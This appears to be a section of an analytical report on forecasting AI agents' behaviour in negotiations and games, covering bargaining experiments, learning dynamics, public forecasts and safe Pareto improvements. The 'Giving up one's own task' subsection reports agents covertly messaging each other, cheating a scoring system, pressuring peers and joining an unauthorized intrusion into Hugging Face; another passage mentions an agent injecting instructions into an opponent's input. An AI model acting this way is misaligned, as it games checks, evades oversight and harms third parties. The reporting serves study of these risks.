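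The seller posted a price, and the two sides then took turns for up to ten rounds. They could send any messages, but only a separate, formal offer was binding, so there was no doubt about what an agent had agreed to.

The most successful model took the largest share of the gains and closed deals at the highest rate. It opened far above its cost and then made measured concessions. Exaggerating one's position sometimes lost the sale in the sealed-price auction from the second section, but ten rounds give a seller time to lower its price. For example, a seller with a cost of $60 might open at $150 and gradually come down. A buyer with a limit of $100 might accept $90, while one with a limit of $75 would hold out until the price fell to $70. The seller would earn more from the first buyer and still sell to the second.

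As buyers, models that conceded quickly got the smallest share of the gains and made the fewest deals. The stronger models took a similar share whether the item was cheap or expensive. The weaker ones did well only on expensive items, where the wide gap between the buyer's and seller's limits made up for their mistakes.

A forecaster could also rely on the agents to keep to their price limits. When some price satisfied both limits, each model agreed to a price outside its own limit in less than 1 percent of negotiations. When no price did, sellers broke their limits in at most 2.3 percent of negotiations and buyers in at most 0.4 percent. So a forecaster who knows both limits can predict the range of possible prices almost perfectly, and knowing the models helps to predict where in that range the price will fall.

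But the agents' prompts told them to check every deal against their limit, and recommended ambitious opening offers and shrinking concessions. The experiment therefore shows how well the models carried out a strategy they were given, not which strategy they would have chosen. With other instructions, agents can be much less disciplined. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes an agent that agreed to pay $900 for a phone when its owner wanted to spend $500.

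All five models also date from 2025, and further training can change how a model bargains. When Bergemann and colleagues trained small open models to imitate examples of bargaining, the models' share of the gains roughly doubled, but they made fewer deals. Training them further through trial and error against a fixed opponent restored the number of deals but reduced their share somewhat.

Language models may also bargain more smoothly with one another than they would with people or other kinds of agents. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several leading language models and specially built statistical agents in the same trading games. People and language models achieved similar total gains within their own groups, but they bargained differently. The language models made cautious, generous offers that other language models usually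 accepted, while people proposed trades they considered fair and were refused more often. The statistical agents gained the most by making aggressive proposals, which were often rejected. Because people and language models bargained differently, their similar totals might be a poor guide to how a market containing both would behave.

### Bargaining over real goods

In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude agents buy and sell belongings for them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that each agent interviewed its owner, received a $100 budget and then negotiated without further human involvement. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, for goods including a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls.

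Anthropic ran four versions of this market at once, but only one led to real exchanges. Two versions used only Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. This let Anthropic compare sales of the same item by different models. For example, the same buyer paid $38 for a broken folding bicycle when Haiku was selling it and $65 when Opus was.

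Across the 161 items that sold in at least two versions, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so these differences were 12 or 13 percent. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. Stanford HAI reports that buyers whose agents were weaker than the seller's also did worse, but by only about 2 percent. A forecaster can therefore be fairly confident that a stronger model will help its user, but not about how much.

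Some owners asked their agents to be friendly and others told them to bargain hard. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, mainly because they had named higher asking prices in their interviews. After accounting for that, Anthropic found that aggressive instructions had no significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale.

Many owners could not tell which model had served them better. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred the results from Opus and 11 preferred those from Haiku. A split at least this uneven would arise by chance about a third of the time. They also rated deals made by the two models as equally fair. Owners' complaints would therefore be a poor way to detect that some agents were losing to others.

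Project Deal was a pilot study with volunteers who all worked for the same company and had little reason to exploit each other. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled follow-up in which agents traded books on behalf of employees in six offices. Anthropic then reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. Again, the model affected the results of negotiations more than the instructions did.

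In the sequel, agents also often misjudged their owners' preferences before any bargaining began. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its owner's on 61 percent of pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Anthropic found that the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about their owners, not because they traded badly. Each agent acts on its own estimate of what its owner wants, so someone who knew the owners' exact preferences could still mispredict the trades.

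### Does it pay to be ruthless?

In the book market, agents told to be tough did slightly better than the others, according to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the *Financial Times*. Some more cooperative agents accepted books their owners had ranked lower so that everyone would get one.

A much larger competition seems to have had the opposite result. Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and colleagues invited people from more than 40 countries to design negotiating agents, which then met in over 180,000 negotiations. GlobeNewswire's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports that warm agents consistently did better than cold and ruthless ones. One entrant told their agent to ignore fairness and focus only on winning. Other agents often walked away from it, so it ended up with few deals and little profit. According to MIT Sloan, the business school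 where Curhan teaches, many of the designers had assumed that a ruthless agent would win.

The results conflict less than they appear to, because an agent can be friendly without being generous. One of the effective agents in the competition was instructed to build rapport like a therapist, then use what it learned to get as much value as it could. The buyers that did badly in Bergemann and colleagues' experiment were those that conceded quickly on price. A forecaster should therefore pay more attention to an agent's pattern of offers than to its tone.

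How well a strategy does also depends on the other agents in the market. A ruthless agent fails where others are willing to walk away, much as greedy proposers fail against Yudkowsky's refusal policy, but it might do well among agents that accept almost anything. The competition's result holds for the particular mix of agents that people entered.

Some agents also did things that the usual models of bargaining leave out. 凤凰网 mentions one from Vaccaro's research that tried to make its opponent reveal private information by inserting instructions into the opponent's input. A payoff table lists only the moves the forecaster has thought of, so it could miss an attempt to change how an opponent reasons instead of making it an offer.

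### Whom agents believe

Agents that negotiate or work together also have to decide whether to believe each other. Anthropic tested this by having an agent make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted sources. One source lied at a fixed rate, and the agent wasn't warned that any might be unreliable. The reports overlapped, so the agent could identify the liar from contradictions. As the rate of lying increased, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 percent.

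In another experiment, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts all four knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also had facts of its own that together showed the other option was better. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents were right in about 85 percent of 400 episodes, but groups of the other models were right in only 17 to 36 percent.

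Most of these groups did worse than a coin toss, which would have been right half the time, so their errors were predictable. An observer who knew only the facts all the agents shared could have predicted most models' decisions fairly well by assuming they would choose the option those facts favoured. For Mythos 5, that prediction would have been wrong about 85 percent of the time. In both experiments, all the agents or sources were new to each other, so the results don't show how trust develops between agents that interact repeatedly.

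### Giving up one's own task

The forecasts in earlier sections mostly assume that each agent pursues its own goal. An incident in July 2026 puts this in doubt. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on separate security tasks and meant to keep them isolated from each other. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them had discovered a way to exchange messages. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and they worked together on ways to cheat the scoring system. About 700 later took part in an unauthorized intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

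Some of these agents risked failing their own tasks to obtain information for what they called the collective. For example, several volunteered for an experiment that would almost certainly ruin their own task if it failed. A few agents looked for others that had little of their computing budget left and persuaded them to take such risks, sometimes putting considerable pressure on them. Some volunteers ended their own runs this way while passing useful information to the rest.

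This behaviour is not necessarily as selfless as it sounds. One recruiter argued that the agent it was addressing had already spoiled its chance of a good score and so had nothing to lose. Suppose that an agent has a probability p of completing its own task, and that by giving it up it can raise the chances of N others by d each. If it values another agent's success w times as much as its own, it should give up its task when

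w × N × d > p.

With p = 0.02, N = 100 and d = 0.01, the agent needs to value another's success only one fiftieth as much as its own, compared with half as much if p were 0.5. Slight concern for others can produce a dramatic sacrifice when an agent's own prospects are poor. Payoffs can include this concern, but a forecaster who treated each agent's score as its payoff would get these cases wrong.

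Whether agents would join the intrusion was more predictable than whether they would make sacrifices. Over 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the intrusion quickly took part in it. They recognized that it was outside their task and unethical, but they thought it would help the group's research, and they were generally inclined to help their peers. But Wijk and colleagues studied only agents that had found the board, a small minority of those OpenAI had started, so the 90 percent figure is weak evidence of what an average agent would do.

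The evidence comes from one incident rather than a controlled experiment. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which gave them over a thousand transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions.

Nobody has established why the agents made these sacrifices. i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (November 2026) presented three hypotheses from Or Rubin, a sociologist at Tel Aviv University. The agents may give in to repeated requests because developers train models to be agreeable. They may imitate the many examples of solidarity in the human writing they learn from, or their training may have rewarded groups of agents for a shared result.

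These explanations would lead to different forecasts. If the agents were giving in to pressure, a forecaster needs to know who will talk to them, and an agent that nobody pressures should finish its own task. If group rewards taught them to make sacrifices, they might do so without being asked, and the developer who chose those rewards would have the best chance of predicting it.

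## Can an outside observer or a developer forecast what the agents will do?

Forecasters sometimes need to know only the overall results, not an agent's next move. A regulator may only want to know how many bargains will fail this year, and a developer may only want to know whether its agent will lose money overall. Such results can be regular even when the agents predict each other badly.

### Steady averages from poor predictions

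The third section described two players of matching pennies, Even and Odd, who each respond to how often the other has shown heads so far. Game theorists call this way of learning fictitious play. Over 1,000 rounds, Even shows heads 483 times and Odd 505 times, both close to the equilibrium frequency of one half. But unlike coin tosses, their choices come in longer and longer runs. In rounds 904 to 946, both players show tails every time, and for the next 44 rounds Even shows tails while Odd shows heads.

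An observer who always predicted that both players would repeat their last choices would be right about both in 955 of the 999 rounds after the first. The players' own guesses are right only about half the time, because each counts the other's past choices but ignores their order. The observer would lose this advantage by sharing the method with the players. If Odd started using it, Odd would win nearly every round until Even changed its method too.

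*A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2000) describes another way of learning, which is based on regret and comes with a guarantee for every game with finitely many players and actions. Suppose A has swerved in six of ten rounds of Chicken, and B swerved in four of those six. A earned 14 in the six rounds (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) and would have earned 16 by going straight each time (4 × 4 + 2 × 0). A's regret for swerving is this difference averaged over all ten rounds, or 0.2. If A swerved in the latest round, it goes straight in the next round with a probability proportional to the regret, such as 2 percent, and otherwise swerves again. A needs to know only its own payoffs and the record of play, and doesn't have to forecast anything.

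Hart and Mas-Colell proved that if every player uses this rule, the long-run frequencies of the players' joint choices approach the set of correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, the players choose as if a referee had privately told each of them what to do. Each player does best to obey if the others obey. The traffic light in the first section is an example. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which each player's instruction is independent of the others' instructions.

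In Chicken, this means that crashes make up at most a third of all meetings in the long run. A driver has reason to obey an instruction to go straight only if the other driver is at least as likely to swerve as to go straight, so crashes can't be more common than either of the two outcomes in which only one driver swerves. An insurer could use the one-third limit without knowing what any driver believes. But the crash rate could be anything from zero to a third, and it might keep drifting, because the theorem doesn't imply that the frequencies settle at one equilibrium.

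The observer can check whether play is approaching the set of correlated equilibria without knowing how the agents learn. Hart and Mas-Colell showed that this happens exactly when every player's regrets shrink to zero, and anyone with the payoffs and the record of play can calculate these regrets. If they are still large after thousands of rounds, the limit of one third may not hold.

### Learning that never settles

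A Nash equilibrium would usually give a more precise forecast, but learning doesn't always lead to one. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) calls learning "uncoupled" if how each player adjusts does not depend on the other players' payoffs. Fictitious play and the regret rule are both uncoupled. The paper proves that when players adjust smoothly and continuously to each other's current strategies, no uncoupled rule always leads to a Nash equilibrium, even among games that have only one.

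One version of their proof uses a game with three players and two actions. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. In the only equilibrium, everyone chooses each action half the time. Suppose that players 2 and 3 do this, but player 1 chooses the first action 51 percent of the time. If player 3's payoffs were slightly different, these strategies would be the equilibrium, so player 1 would have to stay at 51 percent. Player 1's adjustments can't depend on player 3's payoffs, so player 1 must also stay at 51 percent in the original game, even though the equilibrium there is 50 percent.

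The same is true of the other two players, so no player directly corrects their own small errors. The rates at which small disturbances grow or shrink therefore add up to zero. This means the disturbances can't all shrink, so the players do not reliably return to the equilibrium.

The theorem has exceptions. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, each player can work out the other's payoffs from their own, and some uncoupled rules reach equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell's *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* also shows that if a game has an equilibrium without randomization, players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can be sure to reach one. Language models can often infer an opponent's payoffs from the description of the game, so their learning need not be uncoupled. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that AI agents will fail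 to reach equilibrium, but it does mean that an observer can't assume they will reach it just because they have had plenty of practice.

Learning can also be chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in the starting point grow exponentially. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, found chaos in rock-paper-scissors when two players tried to improve their scores by gradually adjusting how often they used each move. The players' strategies followed simple paths from some starting points and complicated ones from others.

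Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, looked at how common this is when players have many options. They generated two-player games with random payoffs and 50 possible moves for each player. Every move has a score, Q, which the player updates at each step:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + the move's average payoff against the opponent's current strategy

The player then chooses each move with a probability proportional to e^(βQ). A larger α makes the player forget the past faster, and a larger β makes it favour high-scoring moves more strongly.

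Learning tended to settle when the players forgot quickly and one player's gain was nearly the other's loss. It tended to become chaotic or cycle when the players had long memories and their payoffs were unrelated. Galla and Farmer found the most complicated behaviour when the players had long memories and moderately opposed interests, and they say they do not understand why. In a chaotic game, the probabilities of the players' moves never stop changing, so an observer cannot rely on a fixed probability like the one half in Chicken. A move might be very likely for a short time and then almost never appear.

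Chaos limits how far ahead anyone can forecast from measurements. Suppose an observer's error about the players' current probabilities doubles every ten rounds. Measuring the probabilities a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about 100 rounds, since ten doublings multiply the error by 1,024.

An observer could also search the records for a moment that resembles the present and predict that the same events will follow. Whether this works depends on the dimension of the chaos, which is roughly how many independent numbers are needed to describe the players' position in the pattern. If a good match has to be within a tenth of the possible range on each number, the observer needs about 100 records for two numbers and about 10²⁰ for 20. Galla and Farmer conclude that high-dimensional chaos is effectively random, and they conjecture that some games are impossible to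 learn by any method. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) shows that chaos can occur even when each player has only two actions, but the dimension is then low, so records could still be useful.

Several kinds of forecast remain possible. The next few rounds may be predictable, and so may long-run averages, much as the climate is easier to predict than the weather. In Galla and Farmer's chaotic games, payoffs changed in bursts separated by calm periods, as prices do in financial markets, so an observer might be able to warn of a turbulent period without knowing who would gain from it. Before play begins, a forecaster can also use their results to estimate whether learning will settle, given the payoffs and the way the players learn. Anyone with exact copies of both programs, their memories and their random numbers can forecast play by running the copies ahead, because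 the copies start with no error that could grow.

More players and faster learning can make agents harder to predict. Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) found in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* that the range of conditions under which learning settles shrinks to nothing as the number of players increases. In an example from *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, a population with two types of agents settles when they learn slowly but becomes unstable or chaotic when they all learn faster. If an update makes agents learn faster, an observer's earlier records of their behavior could therefore become misleading.

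These results come from mathematical models of learning. Galla and Farmer note that estimates from experiments with people lie near or inside the chaotic range, but most of those experiments used simple games. An agent whose language model has fixed parameters learns in yet another way, from the text in its context and any notes it keeps. It is unclear how often such agents would behave chaotically.

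### Forecasts that the agents can read

Suppose that instead of keeping the forecast private, an observer publishes the share, p, of delivery agents that will use a certain bridge. More agents avoid the bridge when they expect more traffic, so suppose the share that uses it is 0.9 − 0.6p. If the observer publishes 50 percent, 60 percent will use the bridge. If the observer publishes 60 percent, 54 percent will. The forecast comes true only if p = 0.9 − 0.6p, which gives p = 0.5625. A forecast of 56.25 percent is therefore self-consistent, meaning that it is correct even after every agent has read and reacted to it.

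An observer who didn't know the formula could find this figure by publishing each day's result as the next day's forecast. The forecasts would be 50, 60, 54, 57.6, 55.4 percent and so on, with each error 0.6 times the one before. This works only if the agents react mildly to the forecast. If the share were 1.3 − 1.5p, kept between 0 and 1, the self-consistent forecast would be 52 percent. But an observer who started at 50 would then publish 55, 47.5 and 58.75, moving further from 52 each time.

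In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) points out that the forecaster in Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) has to know how people will respond to the forecast, including how much they will believe it. A correct public forecast may therefore exist without anyone being able to find it.

As the first section explained, the proof that such a forecast exists also requires that the response have no jumps. Copies of one model could easily violate this condition. Suppose all the delivery agents use the bridge if the forecast is below 50 percent, and all avoid it otherwise. Any forecast below 50 percent fills the bridge, and any other forecast empties it, so no published figure comes true. Agents with different thresholds would respond more gradually. According to *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980),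 a statistically correct public forecast may also fail to exist in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* handles jumps by letting the forecaster choose the published figure at random. For the bridge, the observer could publish 49 percent on half the days and 51 percent on the others. All the agents would use the bridge on the 49 percent days and none would on the 51 percent days, so the average share would be 50 percent, the same as the average forecast. The method learns from past forecasts and their results, so the forecaster doesn't need to know in advance how the agents will respond. But each day's forecast would be wrong by 51 percentage points, so it would be of little use to a driver.

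When agents tend to do what they expect others to do, a forecaster may have a reason to publish a false forecast. Suppose several sellers have agreed on a minimum price, and each is more willing to keep the agreement if it expects the others to. Suppose also that if an observer publishes a probability p that the agreement will hold, the true probability becomes 0.2 + 0.6p. Only a forecast of 50 percent then matches the probability that results from publishing it.

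A common score for such a forecast is the squared difference between p and the outcome, which is 1 if the agreement holds and 0 if it fails. Lower scores are better.

| Published probability | Probability that the agreement holds | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

The only honest forecast has the worst score, because it leaves the outcome as uncertain as a coin toss. A forecaster paid for accuracy would earn more by announcing that the agreement was certain to hold or certain to fail. A comment on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* explains that such a forecaster can gain both by being more accurate and by making the outcome more predictable. Either extreme forecast would pay the observer of these sellers the same amount, but one would make the agreement four times as likely to hold as the other.

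Palacio-Vera calls agents like these sellers "trackers" and agents like those at the bridge "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect most others to do. In his model, if a correct private forecast is possible for a group with many hermits, a correct public one is too. In a group almost entirely of trackers, a forecaster can be right in public without being able to predict the group in private, as long as everyone believes the forecast, because it then sets everyone's expectations. The forecaster's main problem is then credibility. The drivers in Chicken are hermits, so a forecaster can't make both go straight by announcing that they will.

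### Predicting unfamiliar agents from a few games

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling*, tested how well an observer can predict agents that exchange offers and messages. In their bargaining game, two agents took turns proposing how to divide a sum of money, and in most cases the money lost value with each round, as in Rubinstein's model. In their negotiation game, a buyer and a seller haggled over the price of one item.

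The predictor's training data came from games between 13 language models from six companies, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These agents all had the same instructions and differed only in their underlying model. The 91 agents it had to predict, counting revised versions separately, came from a university competition in December 2025. The 34 competing teams built their agents using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash or its lighter version, so the agents shared nearly the same model but had different prompts, control programs and fixed rules.

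The predictor saw only what was public, and had two tasks. The first was to predict whether an agent would accept an offer, and the second was to predict what the agent would offer next. It worked in three steps:

1. It turned each decision into a row of a table, with the rules, the round, the current and earlier offers, and a numerical summary of the messages.
2. A small language model read the same situation. Shapira and colleagues ignored its answer and added the numbers from its inner layers to the row.
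3. TabPFN, a model built to make predictions from tables, compared the new row with up to 3,000 decisions by the 13 training agents and with all the decisions from a few earlier games by the agent in question.

The forecasts of acceptance were scored by AUC, the probability that the predictor gave a randomly chosen accepted offer a higher chance of acceptance than a randomly chosen refused one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

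In bargaining, the predictor's AUC was about 0.67 when it had seen no earlier games by the agent. It rose to 0.72 after two games, 0.75 after four, 0.79 after eight and 0.83 after 16. In negotiation, the best version of the predictor started at about 0.81 and reached 0.85. The predictor therefore performs well above chance on an agent it has never seen, and seeing a few earlier games helps considerably in bargaining.

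With 16 games, the typical error in predicting the next bargaining offer was $473 on a split of $10,000, compared with $552 without the numbers from the small language model. An opponent could use a forecast this accurate to decide whether to wait for a better offer, but not to work out exactly how much the agent would concede.

The predictor relied mostly on the structure of the game. When Shapira and colleagues removed the offers and other facts about the game, its AUC in negotiation fell from 0.83 to 0.62 in one version. Removing the summary of the messages made almost no difference, because the small language model had already processed them. When this small model had to output a decision directly, it did little better than guessing in bargaining and slightly worse in negotiation, but the numbers from its inner layers improved the forecasts.

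Shapira and colleagues also asked a much larger language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to predict the agent's next decision from its earlier games. After 16 games, it reached an AUC of about 0.77 in bargaining and 0.79 in negotiation. Its forecasts of bargaining offers were worse than always guessing the average offer. One disadvantage was that it was given only the agent's own few games and not the thousands of decisions by other agents.

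This comparison may be unfair to the larger model, which had to answer without reasoning first. In a small trial on five agents for each game, reasoning raised its AUC in bargaining from 0.73 to 0.81 after 16 games but lowered it in negotiation from 0.72 to 0.64. After eight games of bargaining, the reasoning model did as well as the table-based predictor. A newer model might well do better.

The test was also narrower than it sounds, because many of the 91 agents were successive versions by the same teams, and all used models from one family. The acceptance scores cover only 72 agents in bargaining and 39 in negotiation. At each stage of the competition, the agents played under at most five sets of rules for each game, so an agent's earlier games were often very similar to the ones the predictor had to forecast. AUC also measures only how well the predictor ranks offers, so a predictor could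 have a high AUC and still give a 90 percent chance of acceptance to offers that agents accept only 60 percent of the time.

The test also leaves out the circular part of the problem, because the agents did not know that anyone was predicting them. Shapira and colleagues warn that someone could use their method to find out how an opponent makes concessions and exploit that pattern. If such predictors became common, developers would have a reason to make their agents' concessions harder to predict, and the predictors would have to learn them again.

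### What a developer can test

A developer can gather far more evidence about its own agent than an outside observer can. A developer that runs 3,000 independent test bargains without a serious failure can be about 95 percent confident that the failure rate in such bargains is below 0.1 percent. Over a million bargains, that still allows for up to 1,000 failures, and the estimate applies only if the real bargains resemble the tests.

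An outside observer or a developer may be unable to forecast what the agents will do, because even the developer usually can't run the agents on the other side. Suppose its agent reaches a deal with 95 percent of flexible opponents and 40 percent of stubborn ones. If one test opponent in ten is stubborn, the developer will expect deals in 89.5 percent of cases. If half of the real opponents are stubborn, the true figure will be 67.5 percent. Running ten times as many tests would measure the two deal rates more precisely, but it wouldn't show what share of real opponents are stubborn. The developer could study past opponents with a method like Shapira and colleagues', but the opponents' owners may replace them with new versions at any time.

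The opponent also writes part of the text the agent responds to, so the developer doesn't fully control its own agent's prompt. The effect of a prompt seems to vary. In Anthropic's market for employees' belongings, telling agents to bargain hard had no significant effect on prices. In the university competition, the agents shared nearly the same model, but the AUC of Shapira and colleagues' forecasts of their bargaining fell from 0.83 to 0.78 when the predictor lacked information on which decisions came from the same agent. Prompts and control programs therefore seem to change how an agent bargains, even when the model stays the same.

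A slight effect of wording can matter in a game like Chicken, because the opponent's best choice reverses once the agent's chance of swerving falls below one half. A developer who saw such a small difference in tests might dismiss it as noise.

Tests also usually involve lower stakes than the most important decisions may. The sums in Shapira and colleagues' games ranged from $100 to $1 million, but no one stood to lose that money, and the teams were competing for a $2,000 prize. Writing a larger number in the prompt does not test how an agent behaves when the stakes are real, particularly if the agent can tell that it is in a simulation, as the models running vending machines could.

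Even if the agent behaved the same way, higher stakes would attract different opponents. Suppose someone could spend $5,000 to find a weakness that gets them an extra 2 percent of any deal. That would earn them $2 on a $100 deal, so they would need 2,500 such deals to recover the cost. On a single $1 million deal, it would earn them $20,000. So if no one exploits the agent while the deals are small, its developer can't conclude that no one will when they are larger. Very large deals are also rare, so the developer may have little chance to learn from the first failure.

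Finally, tests of one agent at a time can miss what happens in a group, as Anthropic's experiments with identical agents showed. This can happen even when the agents are simple and nothing is random. Suppose one seller's agent always charges 2 percent less than its rival, and the rival, which has a better reputation, always charges 5 percent more than the first. Each developer tests its agent against a competitor with a fixed price of $20 and gets a sensible price, $19.60 for the first agent and $21 for the second. When the two agents meet, each full round of adjustments multiplies the price by 0.98 × 1.05, or 1.029. After 100 rounds, a $20 item costs about $349.

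Testing every combination of agents in advance quickly becomes impractical. With ten types of agent, and allowing repeats of a type, a developer would need to test 55 pairs but 2,002 groups of five. Even if every pair were stable, larger groups might not be, since Sanders and colleagues found that learning settles under fewer conditions as the number of players grows. The two sellers are a much easier case. Anyone who knew both pricing rules could predict the rising price with simple arithmetic, but each developer knows only its own rule.

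## What can developers do to steer the outcome?

A developer who can't predict the outcome of a bargain may still be able to improve it, as the fine and the traffic light improved outcomes in the first section. A few methods are meant to help no matter what strategies the agents follow. Others work only if the developer has judged the opponents correctly, or if rival developers or the owner of a marketplace cooperate.

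### Making failure cheaper

If developers don't know whether a bargain will fail, they can try to make failure less harmful. Suppose two developers fit bumpers to their cars before a game of Chicken, so that a crash gives each driver 1.5 instead of 0. If each driver still swerves half the time, a quarter of meetings end in a crash, as before, and the average payoff rises from 2 to 2.375. The average gain per driver is 1.5c for any crash probability c, so the developers don't need to know how often the drivers swerve.

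But the bumpers also give the drivers a reason to change their behaviour. A driver now does better by going straight than by swerving, getting 1.5 rather than 1 if the other driver goes straight and 4 rather than 3 if the other swerves. If both drivers adapt, they crash every time and get 1.5 each, which is less than they averaged without bumpers. The table shows how this result depends on the quality of the bumpers.

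| Payoff from a crash | Average if both drive as before | Average if both adapt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2.125 | 1.67 |
| 1.5 | 2.375 | 1.5 |
| 2.5 | 2.625 | 2.5 |

In the second row, the drivers adapt by moving to the new mixed equilibrium. Each goes straight two thirds of the time, and they crash in four of every nine meetings. In the last row, a crash is so mild that the average stays above 2 even after the drivers adapt, but a driver whose opponents had always swerved would drop from 4 to 2.5. When bumpers make a crash worth 0.5 or 1.5, the benefit comes entirely from the drivers' commitment to drive as if a crash were still worth 0.

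### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. In *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) look for "safe" Pareto improvements, which are changes that are certain to be Pareto improvements even if nobody can say how the game would otherwise have gone.

In one example, two countries want the same desert, and each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand it. A country is always better off raising an army, so both commissions will raise one. If both then demand the desert, they go to war and each country loses 3. If only one demands it, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1.

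The countries can instead tell their commissions not to raise armies, and pay them as if a clash of demands still led to war. The commissions then face the same incentives as before, but if both demand the desert, nobody fights and each country gets 1 instead of −3. Each country's instruction applies only if the other country has given the same one, since otherwise the other country's army could take the desert.

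Oesterheld and Conitzer need two assumptions about the commissions. First, the commissions never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and removing such options doesn't change how they play. Second, they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the choices and the scale of the payoffs. The second assumption is easier to doubt, because Schelling's example of meeting in New York shows that people also use names and context to coordinate. Replacing the worst outcome may also change the payoffs of the other outcomes. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that the drivers in Chicken win admiration by taking a grave risk, so a driver who won a game with safe crashes might get a payoff of less than 4.

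### Surrogate goals and renegotiation

A surrogate goal applies this idea to threats. Suppose someone threatens to wreck a factory unless an agent pays. Carrying out the threat would cost the factory's owner 50 and the threatener 10. The agent's developer could train it to dislike some harmless event as much as the loss of the factory. That event might be the threatener printing a million copies of a meaningless symbol, which would cost the threatener 9.

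If the agent gives in to either threat 60 percent of the time, the threatener does better to threaten the printing, because it loses 9 instead of 10 when the agent refuses. The owner no longer loses 50 when the agent refuses, which saves an average of 20. If the agent gave in to the harmless threat much less often, the threatener would go back to threatening the factory. If the agent gave in to it more often, it would attract more threats. The developer therefore has to make the agent give in to both threats equally often, but doesn't have to predict how much the threatener will demand.

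The two sides could also simulate a conflict and honour the result. In the war model from the second section, where A would win with probability 0.6, fighting left A with an average of 50 and B with 30. If they drew lots with the same odds instead, A would average 60 and B 40.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, build such improvements into programs that can read each other's code. A renegotiation program contains an ordinary bargaining program as its default, which it follows if its opponent doesn't renegotiate. If both programs renegotiate, each works out what the two defaults would do against each other. If the result is wasteful and both propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise, they keep the original result.

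For example, two AI assistants might be arranging a meeting for their owners. The first slot is worth 3 to one owner and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and a third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its owner's favourite, no meeting happens and both owners get 0. Renegotiation programs could make the same demands but fall back on the third slot when the demands clash.

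DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that players are certain their opponents won't punish renegotiation, meaning that an opponent who doesn't end up renegotiating will treat a renegotiation program exactly as it would treat the default. Each player can then switch to some renegotiation program without lowering its own expected payoff, even if the players aren't in equilibrium and forecast each other incorrectly.

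Under similar assumptions, players will also accept a fallback that gives each of them the lowest payoff they could get in any efficient outcome. In Chicken this is 1, the payoff from swerving while the other driver goes straight. This makes a failed bargain only as good as complete surrender, but that could be a huge gain if failure would otherwise mean a devastating war.

### Letting an outsider do the forecasting

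The drivers with bumpers had to be committed to ignoring them. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) look for changes that give the agents no reason to behave differently. One of their schemes works in Chicken if the drivers can pay each other and an outsider, and a unit of payment is worth the same to everyone.

Each driver writes down "straight" or "swerve" without driving. Both then swerve, earning 3 each, or 6 in total. They make payments so that each ends up with what the written choices would have earned in the original game. If both wrote "straight", each pays out 3 and is left with 0, leaving a surplus of 6. If only one did, that driver ends up with 4 and the other with 1, leaving a surplus of 1.

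Before writing anything, the drivers sell the right to this surplus to the outsider. If the outsider expects each driver to write "straight" half the time, the surplus is worth 2 on average (¼ × 6 + ½ × 1). At that price, each driver gets 1 from the sale, which raises their average payoff from 2 to 3. Every payoff in the table rises by the same amount, so the drivers have no new reason to go straight.

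Someone still has to forecast what the drivers will do, but now it is an outsider with no stake in which of them wins. The outsider may lose money if the forecast is wrong, while the drivers gain from any price above zero. Because the drivers could try to raise the price by promising to clash more often, Sauerberg and Oesterheld rule out other commitments before the sale and suggest keeping the price hidden until after play.

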